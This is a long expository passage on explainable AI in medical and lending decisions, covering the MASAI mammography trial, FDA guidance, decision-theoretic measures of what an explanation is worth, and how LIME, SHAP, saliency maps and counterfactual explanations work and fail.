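MASAI, the Swedish trial of breast screening, comes close to what London asks for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without an AI model. The model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Without the model, two radiologists read every mammogram.

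The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so their rate is a better measure of harm than a model's agreement with a label. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the uncertainty range runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show only that screening with the model was no more than 20% worse, and it did, since the top of the range is below 1.20. In an earlier analysis, the model cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

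The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. With the model, screening found 338 cancers and 82 appeared later. Without it, screening found 262 and 93 appeared later. If 93 had appeared later in both groups, sensitivity with the model would still have been 78.4%. The model's group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer that appeared later. Chance may explain part of that difference. Some of the extra cancers might also have grown so slowly that they would have appeared after the two years of follow-up, or never. Early detection may help a woman whose cancer would have appeared eventually, but it exposes her to unnecessary treatment if the cancer never would have.

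Even so, MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists can use a model to halve much of their reading without a large rise in missed cancers, and the result would stand if nobody could say how the model computes its scores. The model also marked suspicious areas on the images, which doesn't explain the scores but does show radiologists where to look. Because no group received scores without marks, the trial is not a clean test of whether explanations matter.

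### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also focuses on evidence about the device as a whole. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what companies should submit and how they should manage a device throughout its life. The appendices cover how to evaluate usability and include an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a model. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency encourages labels that explain what the AI does, what its limits are and how to use it. A doctor could learn from such a label that a skin scanner performs poorly on some patients, but not why it gave one mole a score of 8.

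The draft's recommendations are nonbinding. In one agenda, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of planned guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The FDA is also working out how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the proposed framework as having two axes: how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Neither axis measures whether anyone can explain the output.

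Explanation matters more in deciding which software the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. For that software, a doctor's ability to check the reasoning partly replaces the agency's review.

### Averages, updates and mechanisms

A trial measures the average effect on the people who took part, and the next patient may differ from them. This is a practical form of the generality problem for reliabilism. A scan of an elderly farmer's forearm can be grouped with all the device's scans, with its scans of elderly people or with its scans of sun-damaged skin. The device may be right 90% of the time in one of these groups and 70% in another, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine which figure should guide the doctor.

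Defenders of testing can answer that researchers should report results for the groups most likely to differ. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, though it didn't extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. But the researchers collected no data on race or ethnicity, and they tested one AI system with one type of mammography device in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Doctors use judgement to fill similar gaps in drug trials, but to do that for a model, they need some idea of what its success depends on.

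Companies also update models, whereas a drug's formula stays the same. Almost five years passed between MASAI's first participant and its final results, long enough for a company to replace the model several times. The FDA handles such updates through predetermined change control plans, described in its final guidance of August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a company with such a plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. This is sensible for small changes, but an updated model that matches its predecessor's test score may still behave differently, as D'Amour and colleagues found with models that differed only in their random starting values. Repeating a trial of 100,000 women after each update would cost far more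 than repeating the test.

Aspirin is also a weak comparison because it acts on chemistry that people everywhere share. A trial in one country is therefore good evidence about another, even if nobody knows the mechanism. A model's success, however, may depend on which scanner the staff use or when doctors order a test, and those practices can change within a month. Monitoring can detect the resulting failures, as it detects antibiotic resistance in bacteria, but only after they have affected some patients. Detection is also slow when outcomes take years to appear. MASAI, for example, needed two years of follow-up to count interval cancers.

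The comparison with drugs also covers fewer models than it seems to. Researchers know that a drug works because they gave it to randomly chosen patients and compared them with the rest. The equivalent for a model is a randomised trial of its use, not a high score on old cases. In 2022, Hatherley and colleagues noted a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical models had improved patients' health.

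### Doctors who distrust or misuse the model

Hatherley and colleagues apply London's phrase to the opposite preference, arguing that favoring accurate black boxes could itself be a lethal prejudice. A model helps patients only through what doctors do with it, and doctors may ignore or misuse a model they can't understand. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, a black box 92% and a readable model 88%. If doctors follow the black box in half of cases, regardless of whether it is right, and otherwise use their own judgment, they will be right 86% of the time. If they instead follow the readable model in 90% of cases, they will be right about 87% of the time, so patients will do slightly better with the less accurate model.

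Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists said they wanted a model only to point out suspicious regions, which they would then examine themselves. One said that for that purpose "it doesn't have to be very accurate". Knowing why the model had picked a region might help them more than a small gain in accuracy.

London's own standard answers much of this objection. A trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without a model includes the harm done by doctors who ignore or misread it, so a black box that doctors refused to use would fail the trial. Hatherley and colleagues have shown that a hospital that judges models by accuracy can buy the wrong one. They have not shown that readable models lead to better decisions, which depends on how people respond to them. Buijsman argues that opaque models often make final decisions worse because they are hard to oversee.

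The two sides disagree less than their shared phrase suggests. London objects to always preferring simple models, and Hatherley and colleagues object to always preferring accurate ones. A hospital choosing between two models could satisfy both by running a trial of each. Few hospitals can afford to, so most will have to choose on weaker evidence, which makes being able to interpret a model more valuable than it would be after a trial as large as MASAI.

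## Judging an explanation by the risk it reduces

A hospital that can't afford its own trial may still have to decide whether a model's explanations are worth paying for. It could judge them by their fidelity to the model or by the harm they prevent. The second approach treats explanations as risk controls, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe, such as tests, second readers and monitors. By this standard, an explanation is good if the people who receive it make fewer or less serious mistakes than they would without it.

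The two standards can lead to different judgments of the same explanation. A printout of every multiplication in a neural network would be a perfectly faithful account of how it scored a mole, but no doctor could use it. If a loan officer sees a note that the model treated a blank income field as zero, the officer can phone the applicant for the missing figure, even though the note leaves out the model's other 40 inputs. A skin scanner might display "resembles malignant lesions" as the explanation for a score of 8. That is true, but it only repeats what a high score means, so it could reassure a doctor without giving any reason to accept the score.

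In the 2026 version of *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (2025), Martens, Goethals and colleagues treat unfaithfulness as only one way an explanation can be poor, alongside irrelevance and incoherence. Researchers have mostly tested explanations for something other than whether they help people. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman complains that the field has never properly established what an explanation is supposed to do. Many papers prove that a method is faithful to the model or report that people find its explanations intuitive, but neither result shows that the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

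### Which risk, and who can act on it

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) recommends that designers ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. If the explanation is meant to reduce a risk, designers also have to ask what the recipient can do about that risk.

| Risk | Who needs the explanation | What they must be able to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden fault, such as a shortcut | Developers and independent testers | Design a test that exposes the fault, then repair or withdraw the model |
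| Wrong reliance on an output | The doctor or loan officer who makes the decision | Tell likely errors from correct outputs, and overrule the errors in time |
| Discrimination | Auditors and regulators | Compare how the model treats groups across many cases, and order a change |
| An error that nobody can correct | The patient or applicant | Spot a false fact about themselves, and get someone with authority to look again |

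Wrong reliance includes over-reliance (following a model when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). An explanation that makes people more sceptical may reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance.

A good explanation may achieve nothing if it goes to the wrong person. An applicant who sees the reasons for one loan refusal can't tell whether the bank treats older people worse, but would notice at once if the refusal rested on a stranger's debts. An auditor looking at thousands of refusals would miss that error. The right recipient also needs some power to act. An applicant who finds the error still won't get the loan if nobody at the bank can reopen the case.

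### A thousand reviewed cases

In a hypothetical example, a model is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers check every output and can change it. The number of errors remaining is 80, minus those the reviewers fix, plus the correct outputs they make wrong.

| What reviewers see | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output alone | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| The output and an exact but unwieldy explanation | 25 | 30 | 85 |
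| The output and a simplified explanation | 50 | 20 | 50 |

Reviewers who see only the output change 50 outputs, and 20 of those changes are correct, so they add 10 more errors than they fix. With the simplified explanation they change 70, and 50 of those changes are correct, so they fix 30 more errors than they add. The simplified explanation therefore prevents 40 errors compared with showing the output alone. The exact explanation prevents only 5, although it has higher fidelity.

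The example also shows why the choice of comparison matters. The exact explanation is better than no explanation, but the organisation could do better still by scrapping the review, which would leave 80 errors and cost nothing. An empty explanation that reassured reviewers into accepting every output would also leave 80 errors. Compared with no explanation, it would appear to prevent 10 errors, but only because the reviewers had stopped changing the model's outputs. If the model later deteriorated and made 300 errors, these reviewers would let all 300 through.

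An error count is also only a rough measure of risk, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the cases are moles, and the 50 errors left after the simplified explanation are 30 missed cancers and 20 needless referrals, while the 85 left after the exact explanation are 20 missed cancers and 65 needless referrals. If a missed cancer is as bad as 10 needless referrals, the simplified explanation leaves harm equal to 320 needless referrals and the exact one leaves 265. The exact explanation would then reduce risk more, despite leaving more errors.

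### Measuring what an explanation is worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general method based on decision theory. Researchers first specify a decision task with four parts: the possible actions, the possible states of the world, a score for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state before anyone has looked at the case.

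In the paper's main example, a doctor decides whether a patient should have a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if it doesn't. Skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount, ε, between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient is ill, because without a biopsy nobody finds out. If the doctor thinks the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy has an expected score of *p*, so the doctor should order one when *p* is greater than ε.

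Guo and colleagues then define two reference points and three values:

- baseline = the best average score anyone could get knowing only how common the disease is
- benchmark = the best average score anyone could get by making ideal use of all the information about each patient
- theoretic value = benchmark − baseline
- human-complementary value = benchmark − the best average score anyone could get by knowing only what people decided without the explanation
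- behavioural value = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it

In an invented example, X-rays indicate a 70% chance of disease for 100 patients and a 10% chance for another 100, and ε is 0.5. Someone who can't tell the groups apart has to treat everyone alike. Ordering biopsies for all 200 patients would find 80 cases, for an average score of 0.40, while ordering none would give an average of 0.50, so the baseline is 0.50. Someone who reads every X-ray perfectly would order biopsies for only the first group, scoring 70 there and 50 in the second group. The benchmark is therefore 120 ÷ 200, or 0.60, and the theoretic value is 0.10.

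Real doctors read X-rays imperfectly. Suppose that without an explanation they order biopsies for 70 patients in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group. They find 50 cases and leave 120 patients alone, for an average of 0.55. An ideal reasoner who knew only their decisions could do no better than follow them, so the human-complementary value is 0.60 − 0.55, or 0.05. With an explanation, the doctors order biopsies for 90 high-risk and 10 low-risk patients, and their average rises to 0.57. The behavioural value is therefore 0.02, two-fifths of the possible improvement.

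The theoretic value would be 0.10 for any explanation, good or bad, because it measures how much the decision could improve if doctors made better use of the information about each patient. Guo and colleagues recommend calculating it first. If the best action is the same for nearly every patient, no explanation can help much, so a disappointing experiment would be weak evidence that the explanation is bad.

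Guo and colleagues tried the method on a public collection of hospital records and chest X-rays, with ε set at 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of the baseline, which they took as a sign that explanations could help. They generated four kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with the opposite prediction. The similar patients provided more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP did, but none of the four came close to 0.12 by itself. Most of the possible gain would have to come from helping doctors learn more from the X-ray and other patient data.

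The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the simulated human decisions contained almost no useful information about who was ill. Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' written reports, and they inferred the disease, a heart problem, from two blood tests. The exercise therefore demonstrates the calculation but is not evidence about how well doctors choose patients for biopsy.

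Researchers can still use the method when they disagree about the scores. For example, doctors may think a missed disease is worse in a young patient than in an old one. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every probability at which a person might switch from one action to the other, and reporting the worst result.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has all the model's inputs and its prediction. This reasoner also knows how often each combination of inputs goes with each state of the world. Since a program calculates the explanation from the inputs and the prediction, the explanation contains nothing that was not already in them. In symbols, if *x* is the inputs, *ŷ* the prediction and *z* the explanation, then

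P(disease | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = P(disease | *x*, *ŷ*).

The reasoner's beliefs stay the same, so its best action and expected score do too. The prediction doesn't help this reasoner either, because the model calculated it from the inputs.

Anyone who claims that an explanation helps doctors is assuming that doctors don't get everything they could from the information in front of them. Similarly, the total on a receipt helps most shoppers because adding is work, and a shopper who could add any list of prices instantly would learn nothing from it. The assumption about doctors is safe, but researchers who make it should say which failing the explanation is supposed to remedy.

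Guo and colleagues describe several ways people might need help with a decision. Some people find the inputs too hard to read, and a short list of important factors may give them much of the same information more easily. Others understand the case but choose badly, perhaps because they are rushed, and an explanation might help them judge whether the prediction is right. A person who knows nothing about how the inputs relate to the disease can't evaluate a list of factors and needs direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as explainable AI.

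The proof assumes that the reasoner can see the model's inputs. A family doctor with a skin scanner sees the mole but not the light measurements the model uses, so an explanation of the score could give the doctor new information. The proof also assumes that the reasoner knows exactly how inputs and outcomes are related in future cases. A developer worried about shortcuts doesn't know this, and may want an explanation to find out whether the model will still work at another hospital.

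### Fake reviews and beer reviews

Guo and colleagues tested whether their framework could help interpret real experiments by reanalysing two earlier studies in which people made judgements with a model's help. People in one study decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and people in the other decided whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. The behavioural value is the change in people's accuracy when they saw an explanation as well as the model's prediction.

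| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Highlights on the words that mattered most to the model | +10 (7 to 13) |
| | Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | Highlights on random words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds, including one written by experts | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | The same four kinds | −2 to 0 |

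The framework offers a reason for the difference between the tasks. Without explanations, people were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so they had plenty of room to improve. In the book and beer tasks, the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the failure before anyone ran the study. That would be more convincing if they had made the prediction in advance and had more than two studies to support it.

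The result for random highlights is the most revealing one for the dispute about fidelity. These highlights had no connection with what the model computed, yet they raised accuracy by 7 points. Genuine highlights raised it by only 3 points more, and the intervals overlap, so that difference is uncertain. It is hard to attribute the gain from random highlights to information about the reviews. More likely, people followed the model's prediction more often when it came with something that looked like an explanation, and the model was better than they were at this task.

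If so, the random highlights worked like the empty explanation in the invented example. They improved decisions by increasing deference, and would have made decisions worse on a task where the model was less accurate than the people. To learn whether an explanation does more than increase deference, researchers need to compare it with a fake one, just as drug trials compare a drug with a placebo. They should also check what happens when the model is wrong. A meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite found that adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

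### Means and ends

In 2023, Buchholz set out a philosophical version of the idea that explanations are means to an end. Its central claim, as Boge summarises it in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, is that the purpose of explainable AI is to provide instruments that explain a given topic to a given stakeholder. The topic might be a single output, the link between inputs and outputs, or the model's internal workings. Buchholz argues that the topic and stakeholder determine which instruments are suitable, so no method is good or bad in general.

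The right explanation method depends on the question being asked as well as the audience. An applicant who asks why the bank refused them needs to know how the inputs relate to the decision. If the same applicant is curious about machine learning and asks how the model works internally, a different method is appropriate.

Buchholz adds that people usually want an explanation for some further goal. The method therefore has to make the person understand the topic, and that understanding has to serve the goal. The printout of a neural network's multiplications fails the first requirement. A counterfactual explanation can meet the first and still fail the second. An applicant may understand perfectly that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, and may use this to contest the decision. But the explanation is less reliable as advice, because it ignores how changes in a person's life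 affect one another. Taking a new job to reach £45,000 might count against the applicant if the model also favours people who have been in their jobs for a long time.

Boge objects that naming a topic and a stakeholder describes only the proximate, or immediate, aim of an explanation and leaves out the ultimate one. In Boge's example, people at a conference were asked whether they would rather have cancer surgery from a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, or from a robot that nobody could explain, with a 2% risk. All but one chose the human. The immediate aim of explaining the robot would be to make its workings clear, but the ultimate aim would be for patients to consent to the most reliable treatment, or simply to save lives. Buchholz's further goals partly answer Boge's objection.

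On those figures, persuading 100 patients to switch to the robot would prevent about 13 deaths. A false but soothing story might persuade them as effectively as the truth, and the two would be equally good if only deaths counted. Boge's mention of consent is therefore important, because patients who agree because of a false story have not given informed consent. A hospital could avoid the problem by telling patients the two death rates and how researchers established them, without having to explain how the robot works.

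### Explanation as part of a safety system

In *Co-Explainers*, Herrera, García and colleagues (2026) apply the risk standard to whole institutions. They argue that many harms come from breakdowns in how people and AI work together, and that a single, fixed explanation does little to prevent them. They want explanation to be a continuing exchange in which the system gives its reasons, a person questions them, and the system supplies more evidence or passes the case to a human. The institution would keep a record of the exchange that auditors can check.

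In Herrera and colleagues' loan scenario, a refused applicant reads that their credit score is below the 650 threshold, sees which changes might reverse the decision and can submit new documents. The loan officer sees how much each factor contributed and how confident the model is, while auditors see how the decision fits anti-discrimination law. Herrera and colleagues would judge such a system by its fidelity and also by its results, including how many appeals succeed, how often a challenge leads to a correction and whether over-reliance falls.

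*Co-Explainers* is a position paper with no new data. Herrera and colleagues sort 50 harms into six groups and rate each group's likelihood and impact in words. For example, they rate security and safety harms "low–medium" in likelihood but "very high" in impact. They compare this to the early stage of safety engineering, when engineers list hazards before they have enough data to calculate probabilities. The ratings can help an institution decide where to look first, but they aren't evidence that explanations reduce any of these harms. Some of the 50, such as job losses and energy use, have little to do with whether anyone understands an output. Herrera and colleagues accept that explanations can't remove the economic and political causes of harm.

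One of their proposals could even increase the risk. In their radiology scenario, the system prompts doctors to explain why they overruled it and adjusts how it weighs similar cases. This would help if the doctors were usually right. In the invented example above, reviewers who saw only the output were wrong in 30 of the 50 changes they made, so a model trained on those changes would learn mostly from mistakes. An institution would have to check overrides against outcomes before using them for training.

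Institutions may also choose explanations that reduce their own risks rather than other people's. A bank that wants fewer appeals might prefer explanations that make refusals sound final. Its legal costs would fall, but more applicants would live with errors they could have corrected. Herrera and colleagues warn of "impact washing", in which an organisation shows off favourable explanations while hiding harmful practices. *Nullius in explanans* (Nannini, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a risk assessment for the explanations themselves. This fits with treating explanations as risk controls, since engineers also check whether a safety device creates new dangers.

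### Why fidelity still matters

An unfaithful explanation can hide the fault a developer needs to find. If a chest X-ray model relies on the metal token in the corner of the image, but the explanation highlights the lungs, the developer will have less reason to test the model on images without the token. A defender of fidelity can conclude that fidelity comes first, because nobody can repair a fault that the explanation misrepresents. Boge notes that some philosophers also think people may need to know whether a model obeys certain principles to estimate how reliable it is.

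This is a strong argument for fidelity about the point at issue, but not about everything. The developer needs to know that the model uses the token, but doesn't need the exact weight of every pixel. The loan officer's note about the blank income field was useful because it was true of the model, even though it left out 40 other inputs. If the model had ignored the field, the phone call would have wasted time. This is a serious worry because later evidence indicates that common post-hoc methods can be wrong about the main factor as well as the details.

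An explanation's benefit is also more likely to last if the explanation is faithful to the model. Highlighting random words helped people judge hotel reviews, but random highlights could not warn readers if the model began to fail on a new kind of review. Faithful highlights might warn them by showing that the model had started to rely on irrelevant words.

The risk standard can also miss faults that appear only in new places, because researchers can measure an explanation's value only on the cases they have. In a hospital where the token predicts pneumonia well, an explanation that exposes the token might lead doctors to reject correct outputs. A trial there would find the explanation harmful, although it could prevent much greater harm at the next hospital. Guo and colleagues' framework can account for this if researchers define the task differently. In one of the framework's examples,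 a developer uses the explanation to choose a repaired model, and the score is that model's performance on new data. Researchers would still have to suspect that new data might differ from the data they have, and obtain some.

### Harms too rare to count

Suppose a model causes a catastrophic error in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, and an explanation halves that rate. In a trial with 10,000 decisions in each group, the expected number of catastrophic errors would be 1 without the explanation and 0.5 with it, so the result would depend mostly on chance. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 470,000 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

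Developers can get some evidence sooner by planting faults. They could train several models to rely on a known shortcut, mix them with sound ones, and count how many faulty models testers identify with and without explanations. This measures whether explanations help people find the faults researchers thought to plant, which may be easier to find than real ones. Fidelity tests cost even less because a computer can run thousands of them without human participants. An organisation might reasonably use them to discard misleading explanations before paying for experiments with people, as long as it doesn't treat a high score as proof that an explanation helps people.

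### Reasons to explain that don't depend on better decisions

Explaining a decision can help establish who is responsible for it, even if the explanation doesn't change the decision. Boge discusses a hypothetical hiring system that ranks an applicant called April last, partly because she is a Black woman. If an employee saw an explanation that revealed this and rejected April anyway, the employee would be responsible for the discrimination. Without the explanation, it might be hard to hold anyone responsible.

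Readers of Hullman's essay raised similar points in the comments. One imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to study physics because she is likely to regret it. If the reason is that the physics department mistreats women, some students who learn this might enrol out of indignation, because other values matter more to them than avoiding regret. The explanation would lower their score on the original task, but the commenter thought they should have it anyway. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have defined the decision problem wrongly.

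Researchers could handle the student's case by scoring her decision against everything she values, if they could find out what that is. A refused borrower's claim to a reason is harder to score, because the bank may owe the borrower one even if the refusal was correct and nothing will change. The bank could count an unexplained refusal as a harm in itself, but it would then need a way to decide which explanations remedy that harm. It couldn't judge them by whether they improve decisions, since the duty to explain doesn't depend on that. The explanation would at least have to give the real reason for the refusal, so the bank would need fidelity even if no risk fell as a result.

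## How post-hoc explanations are made and how they fail

If a bank must tell a refused applicant the real reason but used a black-box model to decide, it has to get that reason from a post-hoc explanation. The best-known kinds are LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations. They measure different things about a model, so they fail in different ways.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, works on any model that will accept an input and return an output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. To explain one loan refusal, the program does the following:

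1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the application by changing or removing some of the inputs at random.
2. It runs each copy through the black box and records the predicted risk.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real application.
4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted results, usually a sum with a handful of terms, and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

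If *f* is the black box, *g* a candidate formula, *x* the real application and *z* an altered copy, LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

L + Ω(*g*), where L = Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

The weight π(*z*) is exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the real application. L is therefore small when the formula matches the model near this applicant. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of terms.

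Someone has to choose σ, which sets how wide the neighbourhood is, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for anyone whose debts are below 40% of income and a 50% risk for everyone else. For an applicant whose debts are 30% of income, a neighbourhood from 25% to 35% contains only predictions of 10%, so debts look irrelevant. If the neighbourhood extends to debts of 50% of income, it contains both predictions, and debts look important.

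LIME can expose a fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

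Ribeiro and colleagues also admitted that there may be no faithful straight-line formula if the model's output bends sharply even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing users the result. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an essay on AI assurance, notes that LIME's usual bar chart omits this measurement.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a prize among players who won it together.

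Suppose a model predicts an applicant's default risk as 0.2 when given neither fact A nor fact B, 0.5 when given only A, 0.3 when given only B, and 0.9 when given both. SHAP divides the 0.7 rise between A and B by adding the facts in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the prediction.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
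| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

For *n* inputs, the credit to input *i* is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. With two inputs, each weight is ½, which gives the averages in the table. With 40 inputs, there are about 550 billion sets for each input, so programs usually estimate the sum or use a shortcut that works for a particular kind of model.

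The credits add up to 0.7. Learning A raises the predicted risk by 0.3 if B is unknown and by 0.6 if B is known, so A's credit of 0.45 doesn't match its effect in either order. The credits also don't show that A and B raise the predicted risk much more together than their separate effects would suggest.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive credits with three properties. The credits sum to the prediction, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee the first or the third. The proof takes the value function v as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of v has its own consequences. Most models can't make a prediction with an input missing, so someone has to decide what to put in its place.

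Suppose a bank's data include annual and monthly income, and the model uses only the annual figure. One version of SHAP averages the model's output over likely values of the missing inputs, given the known ones. Because monthly income reveals annual income, it gets half the credit although the model never uses it. Another version treats the inputs as independent and fills in missing values from other applicants. It gives monthly income no credit, but it also runs the model on impossible combinations, such as an income of $90,000 a year and $1,000 a month. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way and offer independence as a simplifying assumption.

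### Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations

A basic saliency map shows how sensitive a model's score is to a small change in each pixel of an image. It is the gradient ∂S/∂*x*, where S is the score and *x* is the image. If the score were 3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, the map's values would be 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this method to highlight the parts of a photograph that mattered most for a given label.

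The gradient comes from the model itself, so there is no separate approximation that could differ from the model. But it describes the model's behavior only at one input. If a network already gives a mole the maximum score for malignancy, a small change to any pixel may leave the score unchanged, and the gradient will then be close to zero even for the pixels that determined the score. Later methods try to avoid this problem, such as integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

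Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image matter, not how the model uses them. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Rudin objects that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which makes both the map and the model look better than they are.

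To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for an altered application that is as close as possible to the real one but gets a different decision. The applicant with a 31% predicted risk, at a bank whose limit is 20%, might learn that paying off $4,000 of debt would have been enough for approval. Earning $7,000 more might also have been enough, and which change counts as smaller depends on how the bank compares a dollar of debt with a dollar of income. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that such explanations could help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones.

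The bank can check a counterfactual by running the altered application through the model. If the decision changes, the counterfactual is exactly true of the model. It may still leave out most of what the applicant would want to know, such as a missed payment that raised the risk more than the debts did.

### Whether a separate explanation must be wrong

Rudin says that explanations "must be wrong" because no simplified account can match a black box everywhere. Rudin argues that if the account agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is incorrect, and people who can't tell which ones are incorrect have no reason to trust the explanations or the model.

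If a bank's model approves 90% of applicants, an explanatory rule that approves everybody agrees with the model 90% of the time but is wrong about every refusal, which is where people most want an explanation. The bank can find these errors by comparing the two outputs for each applicant, and it can withhold the explanation whenever they differ.

That check wouldn't catch an explanation that reaches the right output for the wrong reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a score used to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a linear model that included race as a factor, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, although age and criminal history are correlated with race. Suppose a score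 ignores race but rises steeply for people under 25. A linear model can't match that rise, so if one racial group is younger than another, adding race may improve the fit.

Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That description is fair, and such summaries are useful. If a score is higher on average for Black defendants, that matters to anyone studying its effects, even if the formula contains no term for race. But it is a mistake to treat the summary as an account of how the score is calculated.

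An explanation that is wrong somewhere can still be useful. A counterfactual that the bank has checked isn't wrong, because it doesn't describe the rest of the model. Experiments are needed to tell whether a simplified copy's errors affect the point that a doctor or an applicant cares about.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, redrawing the map each time. In the other they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them, reaching more than 95% accuracy on those images. That network could only guess at the labels of new images, so a good map of it should look different from a map of a properly trained one.

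Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the label. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. A doctor could easily find such a map convincing because it highlights the outline of a lesion, where the doctor would also look.

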